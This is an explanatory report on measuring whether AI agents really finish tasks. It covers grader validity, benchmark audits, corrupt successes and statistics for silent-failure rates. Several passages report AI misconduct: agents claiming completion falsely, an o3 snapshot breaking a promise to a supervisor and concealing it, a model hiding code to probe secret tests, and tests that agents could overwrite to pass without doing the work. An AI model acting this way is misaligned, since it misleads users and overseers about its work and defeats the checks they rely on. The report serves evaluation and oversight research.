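Measurements alone barely improved the reliability of the agents' claims, but requiring measurements before a claim improved it greatly. The evidence that the rule reduced silent failures is weaker, because their drop from 14 to 5 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and two of the four models ran the version without the rule three months after the version with it. The rule also raised the average input per attempt from 211 tokens to about 2,800.

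Claims of completion were about as reliable with the separate checker as under the rule, but the system made them in only 57% of attempts, compared with 81% under the rule, and withheld 11 correct parts. It also produced no more correct parts than a single attempt without feedback. In this study, giving the same model a second role as checker added little that the agent couldn't get by looking at the measurements itself.

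The agents' confidence was a poor substitute for measuring. Without feedback, they reported an average confidence of 0.97, although more than a third of their parts were wrong. With the rule or the checker, confidence predicted success better for three of the four models. Qwen3.7-max still reported 1.0 whether the part was right or wrong.

Measurements did not prevent every false claim either. Three of the five silent failures that remained under the rule involved the bracket with the ambiguous description. In another, DeepSeek-V3.2 built a bushing, a hollow cylinder, with a hole 15 mm deep instead of 30 mm. The measurements included the depth, and the agent noted in its last message that the hole was only half as long as required, but it still claimed completion.

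Rodrigues and colleagues' rule works well for parts because the software measures the entire solid. The orders agent also checked its work before claiming completion, but it looked up only orders 3 and 4. A comparable rule for the shop would require the agent, after its last change, to compare every charge on the account, including the one for order 5, with the order it paid for. The harness would reject the closing message until the agent had done so.

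## What a grader must check

Unlike a shop that deploys an agent, developers who test one set up the account themselves, so they know that it holds five orders and that the agent should cancel and refund three of them. They can give this information to a grader, which may be code, a language model or a person, to pass or fail each run.

Even this grader tests something that is easier to observe than the goal and usually goes along with it. A run can therefore pass although the agent didn't achieve the goal, and the failure is silent to everyone who relies on the benchmark's scores. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, use the term outcome validity to mean that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent succeeded at the task. They found flaws in outcome validity in seven of the ten popular agent benchmarks they assessed.

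### Four stand-ins for the goal

The table shows how four kinds of grader would judge four versions of the orders run. In each version, the agent tells the customer that the job is done.

| What the agent did | Closing message | Fixed list of tool calls | Environment state | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunded orders 3 and 4 and never saw order 5 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Refunded all three orders, starting with order 5 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
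| Refunded all three, but also cancelled order 1 | Pass | Fail | Fail, if the grader looks at order 1 | Fail |
| Refunded all three, but told the customer the wrong amount | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The closing message is the easiest thing to grade and the least informative. Grading it makes sense when the user wants information, such as a list of unshipped orders, but the matching needs care. A grader that only searches for the right order numbers would pass the message "I could not refund orders 3, 4 and 5". It would also pass an agent that recites every record it can find. Zhu and colleagues report that reciting the whole database would pass 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks.

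A grader that compares the agent's calls with a fixed list can detect that the agent never cancelled order 5. But it would also fail an agent that did the job correctly in a different sequence, so this method suits only tasks with a single acceptable sequence of calls.

The environment state is the closest stand-in, because the goal condition describes that state. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the grader accept every end state that counts as success, including store credit if the customer may choose it. The grader should also check things that the agent had no reason to change, such as orders 1 and 2. The correct end state should be hard to reach by accident.

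τ-bench did not meet this last condition. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if the database stays the same. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, while one built on GPT-4o scored 35%. Developers could fix this by also requiring the agent to look up the ticket and explain the rule. They could also pair each of these tasks with one in which the ticket is refundable, so that doing nothing fails half the time.

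A grader should check the effect of an action rather than a record of it. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack web applications, and for one kind of attack its grader searched the database log for a SLEEP command, which makes the database pause. An agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even where it never ran. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. The equivalent mistake in the orders job would be to count calls to the refund tool instead of refunds.

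### Grading the procedure

The last row of the table is a corrupt success because the database is correct but the agent misinformed the customer. Cao and colleagues look for such runs with four consistency checks.

| Check | What it compares | A violation in the orders job |
|---|---|---|
| Data faithfulness | Tool results and the agent's statements | The tool returns a refund of $40, but the agent tells the customer $60. |
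| Policy faithfulness | The shop's rules and what the agent says about them | The agent promises the money in two days, but the rules say ten. |
| Policy compliance | The shop's rules and the agent's actions | The agent issues a refund without the confirmation that the rules require. |
| Execution consistency | The agent's statements and its actions | The agent says it refunded order 4 but never called the refund tool. |

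A language-model judge reads the whole transcript, along with the policy and the answer key, and decides whether the run passes each check. It also decides whether the agent respected the user's explicit wishes and whether it answered every direct question. The gated success score combines these verdicts with the benchmark's own:

*U*′ = *U* × *I*_pc × *I*_pf × *I*_ec × *I*_df × *I*_intent × *I*_qf

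*U* is 1 if the run passes the benchmark and 0 otherwise. The first four *I* terms stand for policy compliance, policy faithfulness, execution consistency and data faithfulness, and the last two for the user's wishes and questions. Each *I* term is 1 if the run meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't, so a single violation makes the score 0.

Cao and colleagues applied this to three models on τ-bench, with four attempts at each task. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

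| Model | Tasks | Benchmark success | Gated success | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the retail tasks, Mistral scores higher than Kimi on the benchmark's original measure but lower after the gate is applied. A shop that chose by the original score would get the model that more often misinforms customers or breaks rules.

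In one airline run, a customer demanded compensation and falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but then called her a "Gold member" in its handover note to a human agent. The run passed because the benchmark required only that the agent look up the profile and leave the database unchanged. But the human agent might well have relied on the note and paid her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

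The four checks complement a state check but can't replace it. The original orders run would probably pass all four. It gets a gated score of 0 only because *U* is 0, and *U* comes from a grader built with knowledge of order 5.

### How reliable the judge is, and what the gate hides

Cao and colleagues tested the findings of their judge, GPT-5. Where it reported a forbidden or unnecessary action, they compared the agent's calls with the benchmark's list of expected calls and found an extra one in 215 of 238 cases. They checked 150 findings of other kinds by hand and agreed with 134. They also read all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt successes and confirmed 124. Removing the two false alarms among the runs with GPT-5 as the agent lowers its corrupt share on the airline tasks only from 27% to 25%.

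Most of the reported violations therefore seem to be real, but these tests reveal little about violations the judge missed. The judge, GPT-5, was also one of the three agents tested, and it did best. If it tends to overlook its own kind of mistake, its true corrupt share is higher than 27%. Checking a sample of the runs it marked as clean would help settle this.

A more basic objection, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge, is that the gate treats minor and serious violations alike. Two runs by Kimi both score 0. In one, it told a customer that basic economy tickets can't be modified, leaving out an exception for cabin upgrades. In the other, it told a customer that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m.

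The gate also becomes stricter with each added requirement. If an agent meets each of six requirements in 95% of runs, and failures are independent, it meets all six in 74% of runs. The corrupt share therefore depends partly on how many requirements the evaluators choose, and shares based on different lists aren't comparable.

Averaging the requirements would be more lenient, but then politeness and clear explanations could make up for an unauthorised refund. A reasonable compromise is to give a score of 0 only for serious violations and deduct points for the rest.

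### Wrong answer keys

All of this assumes that *U* is correct. According to Princeton's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the benchmark's 50 original airline tasks have known defects, such as incorrect answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. Princeton keeps a separate leaderboard for the other 26.

Cao and colleagues found a task in which good service doesn't match the answer key. A simulated customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a basic economy ticket, which the rules didn't allow. The agent correctly refused, then refused to change the date or add insurance, and finally offered her a new booking for $186. She accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking.

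The run passed because the database was unchanged. If the conversation had lasted one more turn, the agent would have made a legitimate booking and failed, because the database comparison counted any change as a failure. The task's written criteria prohibited only cancelling or changing the old reservation, so a new booking would have satisfied them.

Answer keys can also go out of date. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, relied on live websites, and changes to those sites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points.

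### Tests that reject correct code

Software benchmarks usually grade with tests. Each SWE-bench task comes from a real bug report and the change developers made in response. The agent sees the report and the old code, but not the tests. Its patch, or code change, is accepted if the tests that used to fail now pass and those that already passed still do.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. At least six engineers independently reviewed each one. They found serious defects in 59.4%:

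- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and demanded one particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct patch without that name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered behaviour that the description left out. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
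- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% is a share of the tasks OpenAI audited, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved all the remaining tasks but none of these would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so much of the apparent room for improvement was in tasks that were nearly impossible to pass fairly.

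A model could pass some benchmark tasks by reproducing a memorized answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one task, the tests required a parameter, edit_only, that the description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had this parameter. A pass on such a task is evidence that the model saw the solution in training. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

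### Tests that accept wrong code

Tests can also be too weak, and this is the error that produces silent failures. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework. The task was to change how the software escapes special characters, and the patch did this correctly in one function. But the code that processes web addresses depended on the old behaviour and needed a matching change. No test covered that code, so the incomplete patch passed.

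Several audits have tried to measure how often wrong patches pass a benchmark's tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review of 251 patches by an early GPT-4 agent, 12.75% of which passed but were wrong. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests and found errors in 92 of 584 passing patches (15.7%) on SWE-bench Verified and in 170 of 599 (28.4%) on SWE-bench Lite. The two sets of tasks overlap.

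These figures are shares of the patches examined, and the effect on an agent's overall score can be much smaller. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that UTBoost's tests lowered scores on SWE-bench Verified by an average of 0.70 percentage points. The stricter tests in *SWE-ABS* covered 251 of the 500 tasks and lowered scores by 14.56 points, moving the top-ranked agent to fifth place. The twentyfold difference suggests that the size of the drop depends mostly on how thorough the audit is. Some of the larger drop may also come from new tests that are too narrow.

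*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell whether a passing patch is correct. It describes an audit of 877 such patches from three systems. Running all the developers' existing tests, including those the benchmark had left out, exposed 68 wrong patches, or 7.8%. The auditors then generated inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the developers' own fix. This flagged 260 patches, including 215 that the existing tests had missed.

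A patch that differs from the reference fix isn't necessarily wrong. The auditors examined 77 of the flagged patches by hand and judged 22 to be wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51, so the share that was wrong could be anywhere from 29% to 95%. Sometimes nobody had specified what the software should do with the input, so there was no goal condition to test against.

Agents may also be able to tamper with a grader. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on a file system the agent could write to. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent did not need the password to replace the tests with ones that always pass, and could then score 100% without doing any of the work.

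### Working code with security holes

Security is a common gap in tests, since ordinary inputs seldom reveal a vulnerability. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, the study that confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 runs, checked each patch at four levels:

1. The code is syntactically valid.
2. It passes the available functional tests.
3. A program that scans source code finds no serious security weakness.
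4. A scoring formula finds no likely route for an attack, such as text from a user reaching a command that the system will run.

Code that failed either of the first two levels counted as a visible failure. Code that passed both but failed one of the others became a candidate for silent failure. There were 252 candidates, and the researchers confirmed 170 by reading the code. In 39 of these, the agent had attempted a relevant defence, but an attack was still plausible.

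In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent omitted a protection that the task called for. In one of them, it had to repair code that built a system command from outside input, which let an attacker insert commands. It limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs. In another 52 cases, the agent introduced a new vulnerability, and in the remaining 36 it added a defence that an attacker could get around.

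Some of the systems included a model that reviewed the code. In the three most common patterns among the multi-agent systems, this reviewer let the flaw through. In one case, the planning model left out a restriction on which files a user could request, the coding model followed the plan, and the reviewer checked only whether the feature worked. But the study can't show how often reviewers fail, because it includes only flaws that survived review.

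The 170 cases make up 16.5% of the runs, but this is not an estimate for agents in general. The researchers chose tasks to reveal new kinds of failure, and every system ran on GPT-4o-mini, now an old and weak model. The count also omits any vulnerability that neither the scanner nor the formula flagged.

### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

One response to weak tests is to grade a change by whether a project's maintainer would merge it into the shared code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that does this. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, runs the benchmark.

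Some criteria cover blockers, which are faults that would stop a maintainer from merging the change. Failing any of these criteria reduces the score to 0, while failing a minor criterion, such as one on style, only lowers the score. The grader also checks whether the agent changed files it had no reason to touch. Any tests the agent writes must fail on the original code, because a test that passes on the broken code can't detect the bug.

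Before anyone uses the grader, the task's author tries to get a high score with a deliberately wrong solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference to see whether it fails. A language model can also adapt the tests to the names a submission uses, which should prevent failures like the one over get_annotation. However, the model might change a test so much that it no longer detects a real error.

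People can still dispute a grade based on a maintainer's standard. One task asked for a new function that prints warnings, and asked that every warning message use it. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The program's output was correct, but a later change to the function would have applied only to the first line, so the maintainer had made this a blocker. A careful programmer could infer this requirement from the request, whereas nobody could have inferred the name get_annotation, so this check is fairer than that earlier test, though both may look too narrow.

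Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blockers and puts more weight on what it calls thoroughness. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one part of the code and a closely related part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. Overlooking order 5 was the same kind of failure.

When the new version launched, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. This score is an average, and the share of changes that a maintainer would merge must be at least as high, because a change that clears every blocker can still lose points on minor criteria.

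In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Reviewers kept finding subtle flaws in the merged changes, including a security vulnerability that they reported to the project. Even a solution that experts accepted and users rely on can be wrong, which is another reason not to fail a patch just because it behaves differently from the reference.

### When the grader also trains the agent

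Graders are often used to train models as well as evaluate them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader passed the orders run, training would teach the model to handle two orders and report success.

Training can also teach a model a broader strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, even when it conflicts with the user's request. As long as the grader rewards exactly what the user wants, this model behaves like one that tries to help the user, so an ordinary evaluation can't distinguish them.

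Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy of the model on invented articles and memos according to which the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and the company's leadership prefers double ones. A second copy learned the reverse. If *R* is the share of programs written with single quotation marks, the measure is

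*R*(grader prefers single, leadership double) − *R*(grader prefers double, leadership single).

A positive result means that the model's answers favour the grader's preferences over the other party's. For their main results, the researchers compared log-odds instead of percentages because differences can be hard to see in percentages near 0% or 100%. They gave the two parties opposite preferences because a model trained only on the grader's preferences may generalise them to everyone. They put the preferences in training documents because a model given them in its prompt may treat them as false or as part of a test.

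The validation used three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one trained to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. The method identified the right party in most comparisons. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

They then tested four snapshots of o3 from an OpenAI training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones, while comparisons between the other parties changed little. The trend was clear on some sets and mixed on others.

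Another experiment made a model choose between honesty and finishing its task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed that tool to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
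| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one run, the late snapshot reasoned that the grader would run tests, promised not to use the tool, used it anyway and didn't tell the supervisor. A grader that checked only the finished code would have passed this run, although it is a clear case of corrupt success.

These snapshots had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. But Højmark and colleagues cite signs of similar behaviour in newer models. For example, the independent evaluator METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests.

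Training a model to cheat on tests also made it more sensitive to the grader in general. The average difference on a question of coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. A grader with exploitable gaps may therefore do damage beyond the tasks it grades.

Even a grader that catches most false claims of success can discourage agents from admitting failure. Suppose it gives 1 point for a pass and 0 for anything else, and wrongly passes 10% of unfinished jobs that the agent reports as complete. An agent with a 20% chance of having finished can expect 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 points for claiming success and none for admitting that it isn't sure. To make honesty the better choice, the grader would have to give more than 0.28 points for an accurate report of what remains. But if it gave much more than that, the agent would score higher by giving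 up on difficult jobs.

It also helps to evaluate an agent with a grader that was not used to train it and that relies on different evidence. For example, if the training grader compared order records, the evaluation could check payments. Reusing the training grader would mainly show how well the agent had learned to pass its checks.

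## What an evaluation must report

Most evaluations report a success rate, the share of runs in which the agent achieved the goal. It can't reveal silent failures, because a failed run counts the same whether the agent admits the failure or reports the job done.

### Claims, precision and coverage

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks. Both succeed on 80 and say they completed all 80. Agent A also says it completed 18 of the 20 tasks it failed, while agent B says this about only 4 of its 20.

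| Measure | How to calculate it | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | successes ÷ all runs | 80% | 80% |
| Silent-failure rate | failures claimed as complete ÷ all runs | 18% | 4% |
| Silent share of failures | failures claimed as complete ÷ all failures | 90% | 20% |
| Claim precision | successes claimed as complete ÷ all claims | 80/98 = 82% | 80/84 = 95% |
| Coverage | all claims ÷ all runs | 98% | 84% |

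A shop that trusted every claim would overlook 18 unfinished jobs with agent A and 4 with agent B.

Published rates use different denominators, so evaluators should report counts as well as rates. Rodrigues and colleagues counted 22 silent failures among parts built without feedback. That is 14.1% of all 156 attempts, but 18.3% of the 120 in which the agent claimed completion and the code produced a valid solid. Advani mostly reports false successes as a share of failures, and that share differed so much between customer-service domains that a pooled figure would depend heavily on the mix of tasks.

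An agent can improve its silent-failure rate and claim precision by claiming completion less often. An agent that never claims completion has a silent-failure rate of zero. Suppose agent C also succeeds on 80 tasks but claims completion on only 41, and 40 of those claims are correct. Its silent-failure rate is 1% and its claim precision is 98%, both better than agent B's. But someone has to check the other 59 tasks, 40 of which are already finished, so evaluators need to report coverage too.

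Agent A has a close real counterpart. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 361 computer-use tasks from OSWorld. The agent solved 290 and failed 71, and it claimed success in 64 of the failures. It ran out of steps in six of the other failures, and a content filter stopped it in the last one. The agent had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 model calls. Its silent-failure rate was 17.7% and its claim precision was 80.7%. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), a study of agents that work on desktop tasks in parallel, found a similar pattern and classified 111 of 125 failures as silent.

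An agent that claims completion on every run has a claim precision equal to its success rate. The agent with a claim precision of 80.7% succeeded in 80.3% of its runs, so its claims gave the user almost no information. Agent B's claims are much more informative, because 95% of the runs it claims to have completed are successful, compared with 80% of all its runs. A weaker agent that Kumar and colleagues tested succeeded in 32.1% of its runs and had a claim precision of 44.9%, so its claims were somewhat informative even though more than half of them were wrong.

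### Repeated attempts

An agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Two measures describe this. pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. pass^k, which *τ-bench* (2024) introduced, is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each attempt at a task independently succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k = *p*ᵏ.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Evaluators calculate both for each task and average the results across tasks. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40, while another has an independent 60% chance of success on each attempt at any task. Both have a 60% success rate. Over ten attempts per task, the first agent scores 60% on both measures, while the second scores 99.99% on pass@10 and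 0.6% on pass^10.

pass@k hides the problem of picking out the successful attempt. If the orders agent makes three attempts, leaves order 5 open in two of them and claims completion in all three, it passes under pass@3. The customer still can't tell which attempt to trust. pass@k suits tasks in which an agent can work on a copy and a reliable check can choose the result.

pass^k hides how the failures look to the user. One failure in ten attempts has the same effect on it whether or not the agent admits the failure. For this purpose, a more useful figure is the chance that none of *k* attempts is a silent failure. If silent failures are equally likely on every task, that chance over ten attempts is 14% for agent A and 66% for agent B.

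Evaluators estimate both measures from *n* attempts, of which *c* succeeded:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*) and pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With four successes in five attempts, the estimate of pass^2 is 6/10, or 60%. Squaring the observed 80% gives 64%, and this shortcut is too high on average. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the formulas are valid only if earlier attempts leave the environment unchanged for later ones. In the orders job, the evaluator has to restore all five orders before each attempt.

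### ThinkingBox-Bench

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, from August 2026, describes a benchmark of 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, starting from the same records each time.

Code grades each run by checking the records the agent leaves. In one task, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. The run passes only if the request appears on the booking and the support ticket shows the right resolution. For this task, a language model also checks that the agent told the guest a quiet room wasn't guaranteed.

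GPT-5.4 had the highest single-attempt success rate of the twelve models, at 65.36%. Over 20 attempts per task, it solved 91.12% of tasks at least once, leaving 45 unsolved, and solved 25.25% every time. If it had a 65.36% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded all 20 times on only about 0.02% of them. The model is therefore dependable on some tasks and erratic on others.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper on the same benchmark, covers 18 models, four of which are in the table.

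| Model | One attempt | At least one of 20 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 solve almost the same number of tasks when given one attempt, but Astra solves more than three times as many when it counts only tasks solved on every attempt. Astra is the safer choice for issuing refunds. Kimi would be better for a job where it can retry freely and a program can check the result.

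The last column counts the tasks that a model solved in all 20 attempts. The paper calculates pass^20 differently, by raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, which gives 30.6% for GPT-5.4. A task with 19 successes then counts as 36% of a task instead of zero. Evaluators should state which method they used, since the choice changes GPT-5.4's result by five percentage points.

Microsoft also sorted the failed runs by what went wrong, averaged across the twelve models:

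| What went wrong | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| A tool error, unmet precondition or unsuccessful lookup, with no effective recovery | 77.5% |
| The agent changed a record, but made the wrong change | 12.1% |
| The agent gave an incomplete, contradictory or premature response | 7.9% |
| The agent looked things up but never attempted the required change | 2.5% |

The first row is so large partly because of how runs are sorted. Li and colleagues explain that each run gets only one label and that the test for tool problems comes first, so a run with both an unresolved tool error and a wrong refund counts only as a tool problem.

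None of these categories records what the agent told the user. The paper's analysis of 79,853 failed runs by 12 models comes closer. In 84.9% of them, the agent ended the conversation normally, without an open question. These runs make up 55.7% of all runs in the analysis, including the successful ones. In 67.2% of the failed runs, the agent had also called a tool that changes records, and its last tool result contained no explicit error. Many of these were probably silent failures, but an agent can also end normally by admitting that it couldn't do the job.

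The benchmark doesn't grade the closing message on 477 of the 507 tasks, so a run can pass even if the agent misinforms the customer. To measure the silent-failure rate, the evaluators would have to label the closing messages and compare the labels with the records.

### Longer tasks

Success on short tasks is a poor guide to success on long ones. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. It sorted the tasks into four groups by how long a person would need, with the shortest taking up to five minutes and the longest two hours or more. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two agent designs, which produced 23,392 completed runs. With a plain ReAct loop, average success was 76.3% on the shortest tasks, 59.8% and 50.5% on the next two groups, and 52.1% on the longest.

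The study proposes four measures:

- The reliability decay curve shows how pass^k changes with task length.
- The graceful degradation score gives partial credit for completed subtasks, weighted by importance.
- The variance amplification factor divides the variation in success on longer tasks by the variation on shorter ones.
- The meltdown onset point is the step at which an agent's choice of tools becomes unusually disorderly.

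The curve and the partial score add the most information. From the shortest to the longest tasks, the average partial score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A task that takes a person a long time doesn't always take an agent many steps, and some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls.

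The variance factor adds little information beyond the success rates, because a yes-or-no outcome with success rate *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*). DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 93.3% of shorter tasks and 83.2% of longer ones. These rates alone give a factor of 2.2, close to the reported 2.49.

The meltdown measure uses the entropy of the last five tool calls, which is higher when an agent spreads its calls over more tools. The orders run would peak at about 1.5 bits, below the alarm threshold of 1.711 bits, so the measure would not flag it. It would also miss an agent stuck repeating a single call, because the entropy would be zero.

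None of the four measures separates silent failures from open ones. If each unshipped order counts equally, the orders run gets a partial score of 0.67 whether the agent claims completion or reports what remains. For every run, Khanal and colleagues logged whether the agent declared itself finished or reached the step limit. Reporting failed runs separately for those two endings would have been a good start.

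Long tasks may also be harder in other ways, so comparing different tasks may not isolate the effect of length. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens existing tasks by inserting necessary steps or combining several independent tasks into one. In more than 3,100 runs across web, operating-system, database and robotics environments, success fell gradually at first and then sharply as tasks grew longer. The sharp drop began at a different length in each environment.

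When an agent's success rate falls on longer tasks, part of the fall is the usual compounding of errors. A fair test of whether length itself causes errors would compare the agent's success rate on five combined tasks with the rate that compounding alone predicts. For an agent that succeeds on 90% of single tasks, that rate is 59%.

HORIZON also sorts failures by cause into seven categories, such as planning errors, false assumptions and forgotten constraints. A language model's labels agreed well with a person's on 40 failed runs (kappa of 0.84). These labels help developers decide what to fix, but they don't show whether the agent claimed success. One category covers agents that treat a failed step as successful and build on it. That can cause a silent failure, but the agent might still discover the problem and report it.

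Evaluations need to report silent-failure rates by task length for the same reason. Suppose an agent claims completion on every success and on half of its failures, whatever the length. With the average success rates from Khanal and colleagues' study, its silent-failure rate would double from 12% on the shortest tasks to 24% on the longest, and its claim precision would fall from 87% to 69%, only because it fails more often on longer tasks.

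Recording when the first error occurs also helps. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that the first error in long runs tended to occur roughly a third of the way through, and that agents rarely recovered. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last.

### Faults, impossible tasks and later checks

In most ordinary test tasks, the tools work, the goal is achievable and the result lasts. An agent can score well without having to question a tool result or report that it can't achieve the goal.

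Injected faults show what the agent does when a tool returns misleading output. The type of fault strongly affects how often agents make up answers, so evaluators should report results for each type separately. They should also run the same tasks without the fault, because an agent that treats every result as suspect will detect many faults but also abandon jobs it could have finished. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) combines repeated runs with such faults to test whether an agent that is consistent under normal conditions stays consistent when its tools fail.

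Impossible tasks show whether an agent can admit that it can't reach the goal, because any claim of completion is false. The orders job, for example, would be impossible if the payment provider rejected every refund to a closed account. Kumar and colleagues' agent checked whether each task was feasible before starting it, and refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and no possible ones. The second figure matters as much, because an agent that refused everything would get full marks on impossible tasks.

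Correct refusals also affect coverage. Kumar and colleagues report 23 successful runs in which the agent did not claim completion. Most were probably correct refusals, which OSWorld counts as successes. An evaluator should count these refusals separately from finished jobs that the agent failed to report.

A delayed check shows whether the result lasts. ThinkingBox shuts down each test environment as soon as it has collected the final records, so it can't detect if a payment provider later rejects a refund or a cancellation is reversed. An evaluator can simulate the delay by moving the test system's clock forward, running the scheduled jobs and testing the goal condition again.

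The agent's own checks have deadlines too. For example, it must confirm that an order is unshipped before cancelling it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes reporting the share of required checks that ran before their deadlines, broken down by type of requirement so that many easy checks can't hide a missing important one. The measure counts only whether a check ran, not whether it could have found the problem.

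### Rare failures

The rarer silent failures are, the more runs it takes to measure them. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For *q* = 1% and *n* = 300, that chance is 4.9%. A test with no silent failures in 300 runs therefore rules out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. A deployment running 10,000 such jobs a month could still have about 100 silent failures in that time.

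The upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, so an evaluator needs about 3,000 independent runs with no silent failures to bring it down to 0.1%.

Repeated runs on the same task aren't independent in this sense. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 20 attempts on each of 15 accounts, and whether a run fails silently depends entirely on the account. The test then contains only 15 independent observations, and the true rate could be as high as 18%. In Rodrigues and colleagues' study, the silent-failure rate was 14.1%. Treating the attempts as independent gives a 95% interval of 9.5% to 20.4%, but accounting for their being drawn from only 13 tasks widens it to between 5.8% and 24.4%.

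Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show how tasks and repeats each contribute to the uncertainty. For *M* tasks with *N* runs each, the variance of the average success rate is

(*τ*² + *w*/*N*) / *M*,

where *τ*² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and *w* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the tasks. More runs per task shrink only the second term.

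Suppose the average success rate is 80% and the rates for individual tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, so that *τ*² = 0.09 and *w* = 0.07. With 2,000 runs, an evaluator could test 100 tasks 20 times each, for a standard error of 3.1 points, or 2,000 tasks once each, for a standard error of 0.9 points. Estimating pass^k still requires repeated runs, so a sensible design runs many tasks once and a smaller set repeatedly. Neither set is useful unless its tasks resemble the agent's real work.

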